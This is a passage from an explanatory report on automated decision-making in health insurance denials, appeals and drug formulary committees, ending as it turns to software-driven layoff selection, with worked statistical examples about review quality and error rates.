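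Low agreement among reviewers would weaken the case for human review, since a patient's coverage would depend on who opened her file. It would also make the software harder to test, because there would be no reliable set of correct answers to compare it with. High agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, though. PxDx treated identical claims identically, and Michigan's investigators applied the same wage formula to everyone. An insurer can learn more by having two clinicians separately review a sample of cases, without knowing what the other or the software decided, and then examining the cases where they disagree.

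### What makes a review real

Reviewers first need enough time, because nothing else works without it, but how much they need depends on the case. Five minutes may be plenty to review a vitamin test but too little for a patient with three chronic illnesses and a 200-page record. A regulator could start by asking for the distribution of review times as well as the average, since an average of five minutes could include thousands of denials made in seconds.

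The reviewer also has to see the full record, and preferably form a view before she sees the recommendation. In 2021 UnitedHealthcare adopted another tool, Machine-Assisted Prior Authorization, which points reviewers to important evidence in a patient's file. According to company minutes that the subcommittee obtained, the tool cut six to ten minutes from each review and was never to serve as the reason for a decision. When committee members asked about possible bias, they were told that the doctor or nurse must verify that the evidence is acceptable. But a reviewer who checks only the pages the software selected won't find evidence it missed elsewhere in the file. The tool might improve her decisions if she uses the time saved to read the rest of the file, but probably won't if her employer uses it to give her more cases.

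Authority to disagree is the easiest condition to write into a policy. UnitedHealth's coordinators could approve care without a doctor's permission, so they had the authority to keep a patient in a nursing home past the predicted date. But if the reports of a 1 percent target are accurate, they could not use that authority without risking their jobs.

Employers can penalize reviewers in milder ways than dismissal. Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had handled. A doctor who opened every file would have fallen far behind her colleagues, even if no one reprimanded her. At CVS, an executive's email about reducing "unnecessary" referrals to doctors implied that managers would judge the effort partly by how often those doctors denied requests. The subcommittee warned that this could add to the pressure to deny. An employer that wants independent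 judgement can't reward reviewers for speed, denials or agreement with the software, but it could reasonably reward them for decisions that a second reviewer upholds after reading the file.

Reviewers rarely receive that kind of feedback. Cigna estimated that only 5 percent of people would appeal a PxDx denial. The medical director with 121,000 denials would therefore see about 6,000 appeals. The other 115,000 denials could have gone unchallenged because they were right or because the patients gave up. Reviewers who learn only from appeals will learn which patients complain. Similarly, in late 2022 and early 2023, UnitedHealthcare staff considered using machine learning to flag cases that were likely to be appealed. They said they wanted to make the correct decision earlier. The subcommittee noted that the effort seemed aimed at cases likely to be appealed, which aren't necessarily the ones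 the company gets wrong.

Random checks are better. An insurer could have independent clinicians reread a random sample of each reviewer's denials and tell her the results. It could also put some deliberately wrong recommendations into her queue, using old cases so that no patient is affected. If she corrects 45 out of 50, her review is clearly catching errors. If she corrects five, the insurer should stop describing her as a safeguard until it has found out why. A low score may result from a heavy caseload or a misleading summary rather than carelessness, which is a good reason not to punish her for it.

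Even a reviewer who has all of this may be unable to help if the rule itself is wrong. Michigan's investigators needed someone to tell them that averaging wages over a quarter was unsound, or a way to tell the agency so themselves. The results of these checks should therefore also go to the people who write the coverage rules, because they can correct a mistake for everyone at once.

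## Do appeals catch wrong decisions?

If a reviewer misses the nerve injury on page 31, the baker's main remedy is to appeal. Appeal statistics are a poor guide to how many denials were wrong, because most patients never appeal.

### From the denial notice to an outside reviewer

To appeal the denial, the baker or her surgeon writes to the insurer, ideally answering the reason given in the notice and enclosing whatever the reviewer overlooked. Someone who took no part in the first decision reconsiders it. ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, requires this internal appeal to be a "full and fair" review in employer plans. According to KFF, the Affordable Care Act built on those rules for all private insurance and added external review.

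These are the usual federal deadlines, though some states and plans set shorter ones:

| Step | Private insurance | Medicare Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer decides a nonurgent request | 15 days | 7 days since January 2026 |
| Patient files an internal appeal | Within 180 days | Within 65 days |
| Insurer decides the appeal | 30 days before treatment, 60 days after it | Same |
| Case goes to an outside reviewer | If the patient asks within four months | Automatically |
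| Outside reviewer decides | 45 days | 30 days before treatment, 60 days after it |
| Any of these decisions, if urgent | 72 hours | 72 hours |

A privately insured patient who loses her internal appeal has to know that external review exists and ask for it. In a 2023 survey cited in KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), only 34 percent of people with Marketplace plans, which individuals buy under the Affordable Care Act, knew they had this right. External review covers only certain denials, mainly those that depend on medical judgement. The baker probably couldn't use external review if the insurer had simply applied a 20-session limit.

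A Medicare Advantage patient doesn't have to ask for outside review. If the outside reviewer disagrees with the insurer, that hurts the insurer's star rating, Medicare's public quality score. The insurer therefore has a reason to study the appeal carefully, or simply to grant it.

### How often patients appeal and win

KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) has the fullest figures for Medicare Advantage. Insurers wholly or partly refused 4.1 million prior authorization requests in 2024. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the refusals, and insurers at least partly reversed 80.7 percent of the ones appealed. A new federal rule has since made insurers publish some figures for Medicaid and Marketplace plans too, and KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain*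 (2026) collects them for the largest companies.

| Plans and decisions | Period | Share refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all prior authorization | 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage, nursing-facility admissions | June 2024 | 12% | 18% | 95% |
| Medicare Advantage, nonurgent requests, largest insurers | 2025 | 12% | Not published | 67% |
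| Medicaid managed care, nonurgent requests, largest insurers | 2025 | 14% | Not published | 47% |
| Marketplace, nonurgent requests, largest insurers | 2025 | 18% | Not published | 43% |
| Marketplace, in-network claims after treatment | 2024 | 19% | Under 1% | 34% |

The drop in the success rate of Medicare Advantage appeals from 80.7 to 67 percent doesn't show that appeals became harder to win, because the 2024 figure includes urgent requests and partial reversals at all insurers, while the 2025 figure averages six large companies' results for nonurgent requests. *Patients who fight health insurance denials often win* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), a Bloomberg analysis of the new disclosures from five companies, found that patients won about half their appeals across Medicare, Medicaid and Marketplace plans. The analysis didn't weight the companies by membership.

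Very few Marketplace patients reach an outside reviewer. Insurers refused about 85 million in-network claims in 2024, and patients took at least 5,881 to external review, or about seven in every 100,000. Some refused claims were duplicates or lacked information, and patients may have had no reason to contest those, but they are unlikely to explain such a small number.

### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

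Suppose an insurer issues 10,000 denials. Patients appeal 1,100 of them and the insurer reverses 880, so the overturn rate is 80 percent. Assume for now that the insurer decides every appeal correctly. Then 880 of the appealed denials were wrong and 220 were right, but nobody has checked the other 8,900. The share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 8.8 percent, if the unchecked ones were all right, to 97.8 percent, if they were all wrong.

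Let *w* be the share of unappealed denials that were wrong:

Share of all denials that were wrong = (880 + 8,900 × *w*) ÷ 10,000

The result is 80 percent only if *w* is also 80 percent, meaning that the patients who gave up had cases as strong as those who appealed. Their cases may have been weaker, since doctors probably contest the denials they find indefensible. But patients also give up because they are too ill to appeal or don't know they can, and neither reason means the denial was correct.

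Real figures also leave the share of denials that were wrong uncertain. The national numbers for Medicare Advantage in 2024 imply that it was between about 9 and 98 percent. Select Health's *2025 MEDICARE-H1994 CMS Prior Authorization Metrics*, which covers one insurer's nonurgent requests, lists 2,461 denials, 152 appeals and 147 approvals after appeal. The insurer overturned 97 percent of the denials that were appealed, but the share of all 2,461 that were wrong could be anywhere from 6 to 99.8 percent.

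Even these ranges are too narrow, because a reversal doesn't always mean the insurer made an error. An insurer may reverse a denial because the surgeon has sent a missing note. The chief revenue officer of Duly Health and Care, a large Illinois practice, told Bloomberg that about 60 percent of the practice's reversed denials had resulted from administrative problems, such as missing records or confusion about what the insurer required. If the same were true of our 880 reversals, only 352 would involve a dispute about the care itself, and the bottom of the range would fall to 3.5 percent. A Medicare Advantage insurer may also reverse a denial just to keep it from going to the independent reviewer, according to KFF.

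An insurer can also uphold a wrong denial. *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (Gartner, 2025) collected the outcomes of external appeals in New York and California. In a test sample of 9,745 cases, independent reviewers wholly or partly overturned about 45 percent of the denials. Patients who persist that far probably have stronger cases than most, but many of them would have lost if the insurer's decision had been final.

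The overturn rate is a risky target for regulators because an insurer can lower it by conceding fewer appeals. KFF mentions bills in Congress that would penalize insurers whose denials are overturned too often, and Archelle Georgiou, a former UnitedHealthcare executive, devised a "Friction Index" that gives extra weight to overturned denials. In Medicare Advantage, automatic outside review limits insurers' temptation to reject good appeals, but patients in Marketplace plans seek external review of only about 4 percent of the denials that insurers uphold.

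### The 90 percent error rate alleged against nH Predict

The patients suing UnitedHealth allege that nH Predict, the tool that forecasts the length of nursing-home stays, has a 90 percent error rate. That figure is the share of appealed denials that the company or a judge reversed, and the plaintiffs also say that only about 0.2 percent of members appeal. If both numbers are right, anywhere from 0.18 to 99.98 percent of all denials could have been wrong. The plaintiffs can't establish the error rate without evidence about the patients who didn't appeal.

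It also doesn't measure the algorithm's accuracy. nH Predict forecasts a number of days, so a test of its accuracy would compare that forecast with the days of care each patient needed. A medical director can wrongly end the stay of a patient whose forecast was accurate, or extend the stay of one whose forecast was much too short.

Official figures make a very high overturn rate believable. HHS OIG examined denials of nursing-facility admission that naviHealth, UnitedHealth's subsidiary, issued in June 2024, and found that insurers reversed 97 percent of those that were appealed. The rate across all the insurers was nearly as high, so the problem wasn't limited to naviHealth. But the lawsuit is mainly about stays that ended too soon, and UnitedHealth says its coordinators had stopped using nH Predict for admissions a year before those denials. The inspector general concluded that some patients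 had initially been denied necessary care, whatever tools the reviewers used.

### Checking the denials that nobody appealed

The best way to narrow the range is to have clinicians review a random sample of the unappealed denials without seeing the insurer's decisions. Suppose they review 400 of our 8,900 and find that 48, or 12 percent, were wrong. If we still count every reversal as an error, then between about 17 and 22 percent of all 10,000 denials were wrong, allowing for sampling error. The audit has narrowed the range from 89 percentage points to about six.

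The auditors should mix in some requests that the insurer approved, or the clinicians will know that every file they open is a denial. They should also include some appealed denials, to find out how many reversals corrected an error. It would help to have each clinician decide twice, first using only the records the insurer had when it denied the request, then adding any that arrived later. A denial that looks right at first but wrong with the extra records suggests that paperwork was missing. If it looks wrong both times, the insurer made a mistake.

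A federal audit published in 2022 shows that reviewing a small sample of denials can reveal how often they are wrong. According to the physical therapists' association APTA (2022), the inspector general drew 250 prior authorization denials and 250 payment denials from 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers. Experts found that 13 percent of the prior authorization denials and 18 percent of the payment denials were wrong. The sampling error for the 13 percent figure is roughly four percentage points either way. The causes included clinical criteria that aren't in Medicare's rules, demands for unnecessary documents, and mistakes in both manual and computerized review.

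That result allows a rough estimate of how many wrong decisions appeals catch. If 13 percent of denials were still wrong in 2024, about 530,000 of the 4.1 million denials were wrong. Insurers reversed about 380,000 denials on appeal. Even if every reversal corrected an error, about 150,000 wrong denials stood. The true number was probably higher, because insurers reversed some denials after receiving new paperwork or for tactical reasons, not because the original decision was wrong. Sampling error alone could double the 150,000 or reduce it to zero.

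In a passage quoted by the blog Awesome Capital (2026), the inspector general promises an in-depth review of sampled case files on care after a hospital stay. Federal officials have also proposed making insurers publish the number of requests, denials and appeals. Insurers now have to publish only percentages, so one that reports that 0% of appeals succeeded may have rejected them all or received none. The counts would let anyone calculate the range for each insurer, but only a review of the files can narrow it.

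### When both sides automate

Appeals deter bad denials partly by making them expensive. Suppose that a doctor's review costs an insurer $40 per refusal, that 5 percent of patients appeal, and that each appeal succeeds and costs $200 to handle. The insurer then loses money by refusing a claim of less than about $53. The threshold changes as software takes over different parts of the work:

| Situation | Cost per refusal | Patients who appeal | Cost per appeal | Refusing saves money on claims above |
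|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors review refusals | $40 | 5% | $200 | $53 |
| Software makes refusals cheap | $1 | 5% | $200 | $12 |
| Patients also use AI to appeal | $1 | 30% | $200 | $87 |
| Insurer also uses AI to decide appeals | $1 | 30% | $2 | $2 |

These numbers are invented, and laws that require a clinician for medical refusals should keep the first cost well above $1. But the example shows why AI-written appeals could be a check on automated denials, and why an insurer would want to automate its review of appeals too. In the last row, the insurer still concedes every appeal, but it profits from the 70 percent of patients who don't file one.

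Automation can also make it harder to write a good appeal. The baker's notice might say that 20 sessions are enough after her operation, when she was actually denied because a summary left out her nerve injury. Her surgeon would then send research on recovery times instead of page 31. A language model can write a plausible reason for almost any decision, so a well-written notice isn't evidence that the decision was made for the reason it gives.

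Software that only selects requests for closer review creates a similar problem. In TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*, Stacie Sutter of Ensemble Health Partners, which handles billing for hospitals and doctors, complains that doctors don't know what the software is looking for. An appeal can challenge the denial but not the selection, which no notice mentions.

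### Software that writes and predicts appeals

Some patients already use AI to appeal. Blue Cross Blue Shield of Texas repeatedly denied a liver transplant to Amy Smith, a Kentucky teacher with bile duct cancer. She won approval with help from Claimable, a company that uses AI to write appeal letters, and received the transplant in May 2026. Donald Grant, a Californian with a spinal cord injury, used the same company for an 11-page appeal to UnitedHealthcare, described in HEALTH CARE un-covered's *When Insurance Says No, Some Patients Are Going Straight to the Top*. In the letter, which few patients could write unaided, he cites the 72-hour deadline for urgent cases and demands his complete claim file and a named specialist who played no part in the original denial.

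Success stories can't show how much the software contributed, because we don't know how the same patients would have fared with an ordinary letter. The one large set of results available comes from a press release, *How WVU Medicine Increased Clinical Appeal Capacity 5X* (2026). Over six months, the West Virginia hospital system produced 10,000 letters with AI assistance, cut preparation time from more than four hours to less than one, and won 72 percent of its appeals. The time saving is plausible and would let staff contest many more denials. But the release gives no success rate for comparable appeals written without the software, and Medicare Advantage patients were already winning about 80 percent of theirs.

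If software makes appeal letters much easier to write, people will presumably appeal weaker cases too. The overturn rate would then fall even if insurers decided cases as before, and a regulator might mistake the fall for an improvement in their decisions. A hospital could test the software by randomly assigning denials to staff working with or without it and comparing how many denials each group gets reversed per hour of work.

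The evidence on predicting appeals is better. Gartner trained several small language models on short descriptions of external appeals in New York and California. He first removed the parts written after the decision, because they could reveal the outcome. The models classified each description as pointing to an overturned denial, pointing to an upheld denial, or having too little information to tell. The best model got 74 percent right. GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose model from 2024 that received only two worked examples, got 53 percent. Predicting "upheld" every time would have scored about the same as GPT-4o-mini, because 5,177 of the 9,745 denials in the sample were upheld.

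The models worked from brief summaries without the medical records or the insurance contract, and newer models might well do better. Still, 74 percent seems good enough for some purposes. Gartner suggests that regulators could require faster review of denials that are likely to be overturned. Wrongly predicting that an appeal will fail could be disastrous for a patient if it persuaded her to give up, so he recommends telling people in urgent need to ignore the prediction and find an expert.

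He also warns against using the models to decide appeals. They predict reviewers' decisions, which may be wrong, and were trained only on cases from the small minority of patients who reached external review.

### A second look by the same software

Insurers may be preparing to automate appeals. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New Report*, which summarizes a paper from an advocacy group, describes patent filings by UnitedHealth subsidiaries for technology that could request authorization, deny the request, appeal the denial and review the appeal. The group acknowledges that a patent filing doesn't show that anyone uses the technology.

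A second review helps because the second reviewer may not repeat the first one's mistake. Suppose 1,000 patients deserve treatment, a reviewer wrongly refuses 100, and all 100 appeal. If another reviewer is wrong equally often but for unrelated reasons, only 10 will be refused again. If the second reviewer is the same model with the same file, all 100 will be refused again. A fixed rule that miscounts canceled appointments the first time will also miscount them on appeal.

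Language models complicate this slightly because they can give different answers to the same question. A second run might reverse some of the 100 denials and uphold the rest by chance. Using another company's model for the appeal helps less if both models learned from the same insurer's past denials, or if the second reads a summary that the first wrote, because they will then tend to miss the same facts. A doctor who decides the appeal from that summary will tend to miss them too.

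The rule that someone new must decide an internal appeal dates from when every reviewer was a person. According to KFF, regulators haven't yet explained what a "full and fair" review requires when insurers use AI. They could require whoever decides the appeal, whether a person or software, to work from the original records and the coverage rules instead of the first reviewer's summary. The decision-maker would also have to receive any new evidence from the patient's doctor in full.

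Giving a human reviewer old cases with known errors can show whether the reviewer catches mistakes. The same test can show whether an insurer's second stage of review is independent enough. If that stage upholds most of the wrong denials, patients need a reviewer outside the company.

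## Who checks a drug formulary when the work is automated?

A formulary is a list of coverage rules. A successful appeal gets one patient her treatment but doesn't change the rule, which is a serious limitation when the rule is wrong. When a plan drops a blood thinner, only the pharmacist who reviews the evidence and the committee that votes on the change have to ask beforehand whether switching is safe for everyone who takes the drug.

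### From the evidence to the price

The evidence review that goes to the committee can cover more than the original trials. Staff at CarelonRx, a pharmacy benefit manager, also look for rare side effects in later studies, according to its *Evidence-based formulary development process*. A committee might conclude that the plan needs a drug because nothing else works as well, that the drug isn't worth covering, or that either of two drugs will do. In the last case, the people who negotiate discounts choose between them.

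Suppose drug A costs $500 a month and its maker offers a 40 percent discount, while drug B costs $400 with a 10 percent discount. After the discounts, A costs $300 and B costs $360, so the plan keeps A and drops B. But if patients pay a quarter of the price before the discount, those who switch from B to A pay $125 instead of $100. A benefit manager that keeps a tenth of each discount earns $20 from A and $4 from B. This is why the National Health Council, in *NHC Responds to PBM Compensation RFI*, wants benefit managers to disclose their pay in a form that lets outsiders assess its effect on formularies. A proposed federal rule would also limit benefit managers' discretion over formulary design for selected drugs from 2029, according to Crowell & Moring's *Federal Roundup* (2026).

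The plan then sorts covered drugs into tiers, and patients usually pay more for drugs in the higher tiers. It can also attach conditions, such as prior authorization, quantity limits, or step therapy, where the patient must first try a cheaper drug. A drug can therefore stay on the list while few patients manage to get it.

When the committee judges two drugs clinically interchangeable, the plan or its benefit manager can choose between them on commercial grounds. *ASHP Guidelines on the Pharmacy and Therapeutics Committee and the Formulary System* (Ciccarello, Leber and colleagues, 2021), written for hospitals, accepts choosing the cheaper drug when both are equally safe and effective. If the committee is wrong about that, patients can be harmed even when the contracting staff do everything properly afterward.

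### What the law requires of the committee

Two federal regulations set the main requirements. Section 423.120 of title 42 covers Medicare's drug benefit, Part D (eCFR, *Voluntary Medicare Prescription Drug Benefit*, 2026). Section 156.122 of title 45 covers Marketplace plans (Code of Federal Regulations, *Prescription drug benefits*, 2024).

| | Medicare Part D | Marketplace plans |
|---|---|---|
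| Majority of the committee | Practicing physicians or pharmacists | Practicing physicians, pharmacists or other licensed prescribers |
| Independence | At least one physician and one pharmacist with no conflict involving the plan or drug makers | At least 20% of members with no conflict; members can't vote where they have one |
| Other members | A physician and a pharmacist expert in care of elderly or disabled people | Enough specialties to meet members' needs; a patient representative from 2026 |
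| Written record | Decisions | The reasons for every decision |
| Minimum choice | Usually two different drugs in each class | One in each class, or as many as the state's benchmark plan if that is more |
| Decision on an exception request | 72 hours after the prescriber's statement arrives; 24 if urgent | 72 hours after the request; 24 if urgent |

The independence requirements are modest. A Marketplace committee of 15 needs three members without conflicts, and a Part D committee of any size needs two. Some committees go further. CVS Caremark, a large benefit manager, says its national committee has 23 independent professionals, including a medical ethicist who comments on whether the conclusions follow from the discussion.

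Both regulations require the committee to approve the clinical criteria for prior authorization and step therapy. *Formulary Requirements*, apparently a copy of older Medicare guidance, calls the committee's recommendations on matters such as quantity limits and generic substitution "advisory only". Guidance can't override a regulation, so a Part D plan shouldn't impose a step therapy protocol that its committee has rejected. The committee's approval means only that the protocol is clinically acceptable, and the plan may still have proposed it to save money.

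The rules make it hard to replace the committee with software, because most members must be practicing professionals. The rules are far less specific about who prepares the evidence. The committee must base its clinical decisions on the strength of the evidence, "including assessing peer-reviewed medical literature". A committee that reads only a summary, whether by an AI or a pharmacist, has arguably not assessed the literature.

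Medicare also has to approve the formulary and restricts changes during the year. Apart from maintenance changes and certain immediate ones, a plan needs approval to drop a drug, and patients already taking it keep their coverage for it until the year ends. A plan that drops a drug to get a better discount will therefore probably do so at the start of a new year. Patients who stay in the plan can then get a temporary supply, usually for a month, and the plan must write to them within three business days of processing it. This letter gives patients who ignored earlier ones another chance to act.

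### Exceptions when 20,000 patients lose a drug

Suppose a large plan drops a blood thinner taken by 20,000 patients, and 1,000 of them can't safely switch to the replacement. If 300 of the 1,000 request an exception and 240 succeed, 760 remain without the drug they need.

The plan can truthfully report that it grants 80 percent of these requests, though only 24 percent of the patients who need an exception have one. Reviewers who made no mistakes would grant only 60 more exceptions, leaving 700 patients without the drug. Doubling the number of requests, at the same success rate, would produce 240 more exceptions. If the committee had exempted these patients from the switch, none of them would have had to ask.

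Patients fail to request exceptions for many of the reasons they fail to appeal, and they also need their doctor's help. According to CMS's *Exceptions*, a Part D patient can request a formulary exception to get a drug that isn't on the list or to waive a condition such as step therapy. A patient can also request a tiering exception to pay less for a drug in a costlier tier. For either exception, the prescriber must send a supporting statement. For a tiering exception, section 423.578 requires the statement to say that the preferred drug would work less well for this patient or would have adverse effects.

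The plan's 72 hours begin when that statement arrives. If the doctor never sends it, the plan can wait 14 days before the 72 hours start, so a patient may not get a refusal until day 17. The rules are stricter about the plan's own delays. If the plan misses the 72-hour deadline, it must send the case to an independent reviewer within 24 hours.

A Marketplace patient who is already taking the dropped drug can ask for an urgent decision within 24 hours, even if her life isn't in danger. An urgent exception lasts only as long as the urgent circumstances, while a standard one covers the whole prescription, including refills. If the plan refuses either kind, she can ask for an independent review.

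Plans' criteria can also exclude patients who should qualify. Under CVS Caremark's *Tiering (Formulary) Exception*, patients can qualify if they have a documented reason why they can't take the alternatives, have reacted badly to them, or have responded inadequately to two of them. These tests are reasonable for most drugs, but a patient whose real risk is poorly documented may have to take the replacement and be harmed by it before she qualifies. If the replacement is a blood thinner and it fails, she could have a stroke.

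Some of our 240 successful patients might still be unable to afford the drug. The North Carolina State Health Plan puts a drug approved this way into one of two tiers. In its two PPO plans, patients pay a deductible and a percentage of the cost for drugs in those tiers, instead of a fixed copayment.

### Why rules about denials miss the list

State laws that require a clinician to make denials mostly don't apply when a pharmacy computer rejects a claim, because the computer hasn't judged medical necessity. Medicare's similar rule for drug plans doesn't apply either. The plan's system sends the pharmacy a code, and the patient gets a printed notice that explains how to ask for a decision. No clinician at the plan has to look at her case unless she or her doctor asks for one.

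The reviewer who then takes the case decides only whether the patient meets the criteria. If the criteria require two failed alternatives and she has tried only one, even a conscientious specialist with plenty of time may refuse. A law that guarantees careful review therefore doesn't ensure that the criteria are sensible.

When the committee votes, no patient has made a request and the plan hasn't denied one, so a law about denials doesn't apply. To protect patients at that stage, legislators would have to regulate how the evidence is prepared. They could, for example, require a named pharmacist to certify that the review includes every relevant trial, whether she or a computer wrote it.

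### What AI does in formulary work so far

There seems to be no documented case of a plan or hospital letting AI choose its formulary alone. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because outsiders would rarely see how a plan prepares its decisions. But the membership rules would make it hard for a Medicare or Marketplace plan to do this openly.

The documented uses of AI are more modest. Cencora, a drug wholesaler that also sells services to pharmaceutical companies, reports in *Unlock the future of formulary decision-making with AI* that AI helps summarize research papers and prepare monographs, the written drug reviews that committees receive. Most decision-makers in its study saw potential in using AI to gather evidence, though they worried about security and privacy. Douglas Burgoyne of the University of Utah told Managed Healthcare Executive, in *AI Benefits PBMs, Health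 Plans and Formulary Decision Making* (2024), that AI saves analysts time and helps clinical pharmacists respond faster.

These are mostly opinions from people who use or sell the software. They make the time savings believable, but they can't show how often an AI summary omits a trial or misstates a result. Even the chief clinical pharmacist of InpharmD, an AI vendor, says in AJMC's *Dr Steve Pickette* that the technology needs careful oversight because of inaccuracies and biased data.

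Much the same is true of automated authorization for individual drugs. *Drug shortages could surge 25% as AI reshapes specialty pharmacy*, from Becker's Hospital Review, reports an industry survey in which 92 percent of respondents expected AI to become more integrated into more than half of prior authorization reviews. The survey does not address whether AI would decide those requests correctly.

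In the most ambitious experiment, Williams, Trueheart and colleagues simulated a committee using GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024. *Developing a Large Language Model-Based Simulation for P&T Committees*, their 2025 conference abstract from Cencora, describes the method. They gave each member a committee role, a professional background, an area of expertise, personal sensitivities and an attitude toward the drug industry. The model turned these profiles into characters who discussed the drug and voted. It then wrote a summary with the majority's recommendation.

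The characters stayed in role and never spoke outside their expertise, and the chair's recommendations matched the consensus. But they struggled to discuss their disagreements productively, and some didn't consistently consider clinical subtleties. Newer models may handle disagreement better. The bigger limitation is that the abstract reports only whether the meetings were realistic, not whether the recommendations were right or matched those of a real committee given the same evidence. A simulation like this might help a pharmacist anticipate questions before a meeting or a drug company rehearse its pitch.

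Fifteen characters produced by one model would be a poor replacement for the committee's vote, even with a better model. Suppose a review leaves out an important trial, and each of 15 human members has an independent one in five chance of knowing about it. The chance that at least one of them knows is about 96 percent. The model's characters would tend to miss the same things, as two appeal reviews by the same software would, so the chance that at least one of them knows could be little better than a single member's 20 percent.

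### When software writes the evidence review

Human members aren't fully independent either, since they all read the same review. Suppose a trial compares the two blood thinners in 4,000 people, half on each drug. Serious bleeding affects 42 people on the old drug (2.1 percent) and 46 on the replacement (2.3 percent). A summary could accurately call the rates similar. But among the 200 participants with kidney disease, also split evenly, 4 bleed on the old drug and 8 on the replacement.

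The difference between 4 and 8 could easily be chance. It could also mean that the replacement doubles the risk for one patient in 20, or 1,000 people in our large plan. A good pharmacist would mention the kidney patients and look for other trials that included them. An AI system might do the same, and it could search far more papers. But if it reports only the overall rates, a check against the trial will find no errors in its summary, and the committee won't learn that the replacement may be riskier for kidney patients.

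A member who wants to dissent may have little time to find this herself. Under the *UCSF Pharmacy & Therapeutics Committee Charter*, for example, UCSF Health's 15 voting members meet once a month for 85 minutes and may receive the agenda and papers only two days before. A formulary coordinator sets the agenda with the chair and distributes the evidence. As the charter is worded, five votes can carry a motion. Members then have at least three days to vote electronically, which gives a member some time to read the trial if she already has a reason to doubt the review.

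Dissent is therefore the safeguard most vulnerable to a bad summary. It relies on members knowing something the review omits, from their own patients or reading, which is a good argument for including a kidney specialist. Dissent also weakens if members prepare by asking the same AI system that wrote the review.

Conflict-of-interest rules apply to committee members, but the influence may come from whoever supplies the software. Ciccarello and colleagues advise hospitals to use drug makers' own dossiers with "the utmost caution". A committee can't do that if software has blended a dossier into a neutral-looking summary without attribution. The guidelines require a reference for every factual statement and a clear label on opinions, which would prevent much of this if somebody checks that the references support the statements. Committees could also ask the vendor whether it works for the makers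 of the drugs under review.

The Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2026, may bring some AI vendors under the rules for benefit managers. As quoted in Ankura's *The Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2026*, the Act defines a benefit manager by its activities, including controlling the cost of Part D drugs, whatever the company calls itself. An AI company that took over that work might well count as a benefit manager, but a company that only wrote evidence summaries probably wouldn't.

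Committee minutes add less accountability than we might hope. One entry in Health Partners Plans' *Pharmacy & Therapeutics Committee Meeting* (2023) lists five policies that a staff member presented and records that they "were reviewed", but not what anyone thought of them. This wouldn't help anyone find out later why a mistake got through. UCSF's minutes are confidential and, according to its charter, protected from legal discovery, so a patient who sued might never learn that a member had objected. Confidentiality may encourage members to speak freely, but it leaves them answerable mainly to colleagues and regulators.

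Software could improve on manual work here because it can keep a complete log of its searches, the studies it found and the ones it left out. Few people would write all of that down by hand. If the log were attached to the minutes, a later reviewer could see whether the kidney results were missing from the search or only from the summary.

Planted errors can test a committee, just as they can test an insurer's reviewers. Staff could take an old review, remove a trial that changed the original decision, and ask members who weren't there for that decision to vote on the altered version. If nobody notices the omission, the plan needs a second pharmacist to search the literature separately before reading the first review.

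### Noticing a bad rule after the vote

Exception requests can reveal a mistake that the committee missed. If most of the 300 requests mention kidney disease, the rule is probably wrong for patients with that condition, including those who never requested an exception. A dozen reviewers with 25 requests each might not see the pattern, although one of them might phone the committee's chair after the tenth similar case. Software that reads every request could easily count the reasons, but the plan would have to set it up to do so and make sure someone on the committee receives the count.

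The committee also needs a way to act on what it learns. MedStar Family Choice, a Maryland health plan, accepts suggestions about its formulary and takes each to its committee within two meeting cycles. A committee that met quarterly, the minimum for Marketplace plans, could take six months to consider a suggestion. A patient at risk of a stroke can't wait that long, so plans also have to allow individual exceptions.

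A better use of software would be to find the patients who can't safely switch before the plan drops the drug. Suppose it searches the records of the 20,000 members and flags 1,500 as unsafe to switch, including 900 of the 1,000 for whom switching is unsafe. The plan lets all 1,500 keep the drug without requesting an exception. If the 100 unsafe-to-switch patients it missed request and win exceptions at the same rates as before, 24 succeed and 76 remain without the drug, instead of 760.

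The drawback is that 600 people keep taking an expensive drug they could have given up. If the plan saves $1,200 a year for each patient who stops taking the drug, its annual savings fall from $23.7 million to $22.2 million, or by about 6.5 percent. Many plans could afford that, and the software's mistakes would mostly cost money. But the software can flag kidney patients only if someone has already recognized that kidney disease matters, and that depends on the evidence review.

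## Who decides when software selects workers for layoff?

A drug plan that isn't sure who can safely switch medicines can let a few hundred extra patients keep the old one, at some expense. An employer with a fixed savings target can't keep extra workers in the same way, so a worker can lose her job because of an error in a colleague's file, even if her own file is accurate.

### How software gets into the list

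A manufacturer that needs to cut 400 of its 5,000 jobs may use software long before anyone sees a list of names. Forecasting tools can estimate which departments will run short of work, and monitoring tools can record attendance or output per shift. A model can combine these figures with past ratings to score each worker. Human resources can choose how much each factor counts, perhaps 50 percent for performance, 30 for skills and 20 for attendance. The software then ranks the staff by score and marks the lowest 400.

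People still make important choices, but they may not recognize them as choices about individuals. Raising the weight on attendance from 20 to 30 percent, or comparing workers across the whole company instead of within each department, could change dozens of names on the layoff list without anyone reconsidering a single employee.

Small errors do the most harm close to the cutoff. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with an average of 70 and a standard deviation of 10, so that about two-thirds of the staff score between 60 and 80. The lowest 400 people score below about 56, and each point near that cutoff covers roughly 75 people. If a woman who would have scored 58 loses three points because her ratings cover months of cancer treatment, she falls behind about 240 colleagues and onto the layoff list.

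### What employers and managers report

Nobody knows how many layoff lists come from software. In the best survey of software in management, the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six member countries. None of the 15 uses on its list is layoff selection. The closest is sanctioning poor performance, which 14 percent reported across all the countries. In the United States, 90 percent said their firm had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79 percent in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40 percent in Japan. These tools include software that allocates shifts.

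A study for the European Commission found that a quarter of Europe's workplaces had automated decisions that managers used to make (Desmarais, 2025). In a law firm's survey, 54 percent of employers used AI in human resources (HR Dive, 2026). Neither figure is specific to layoffs.

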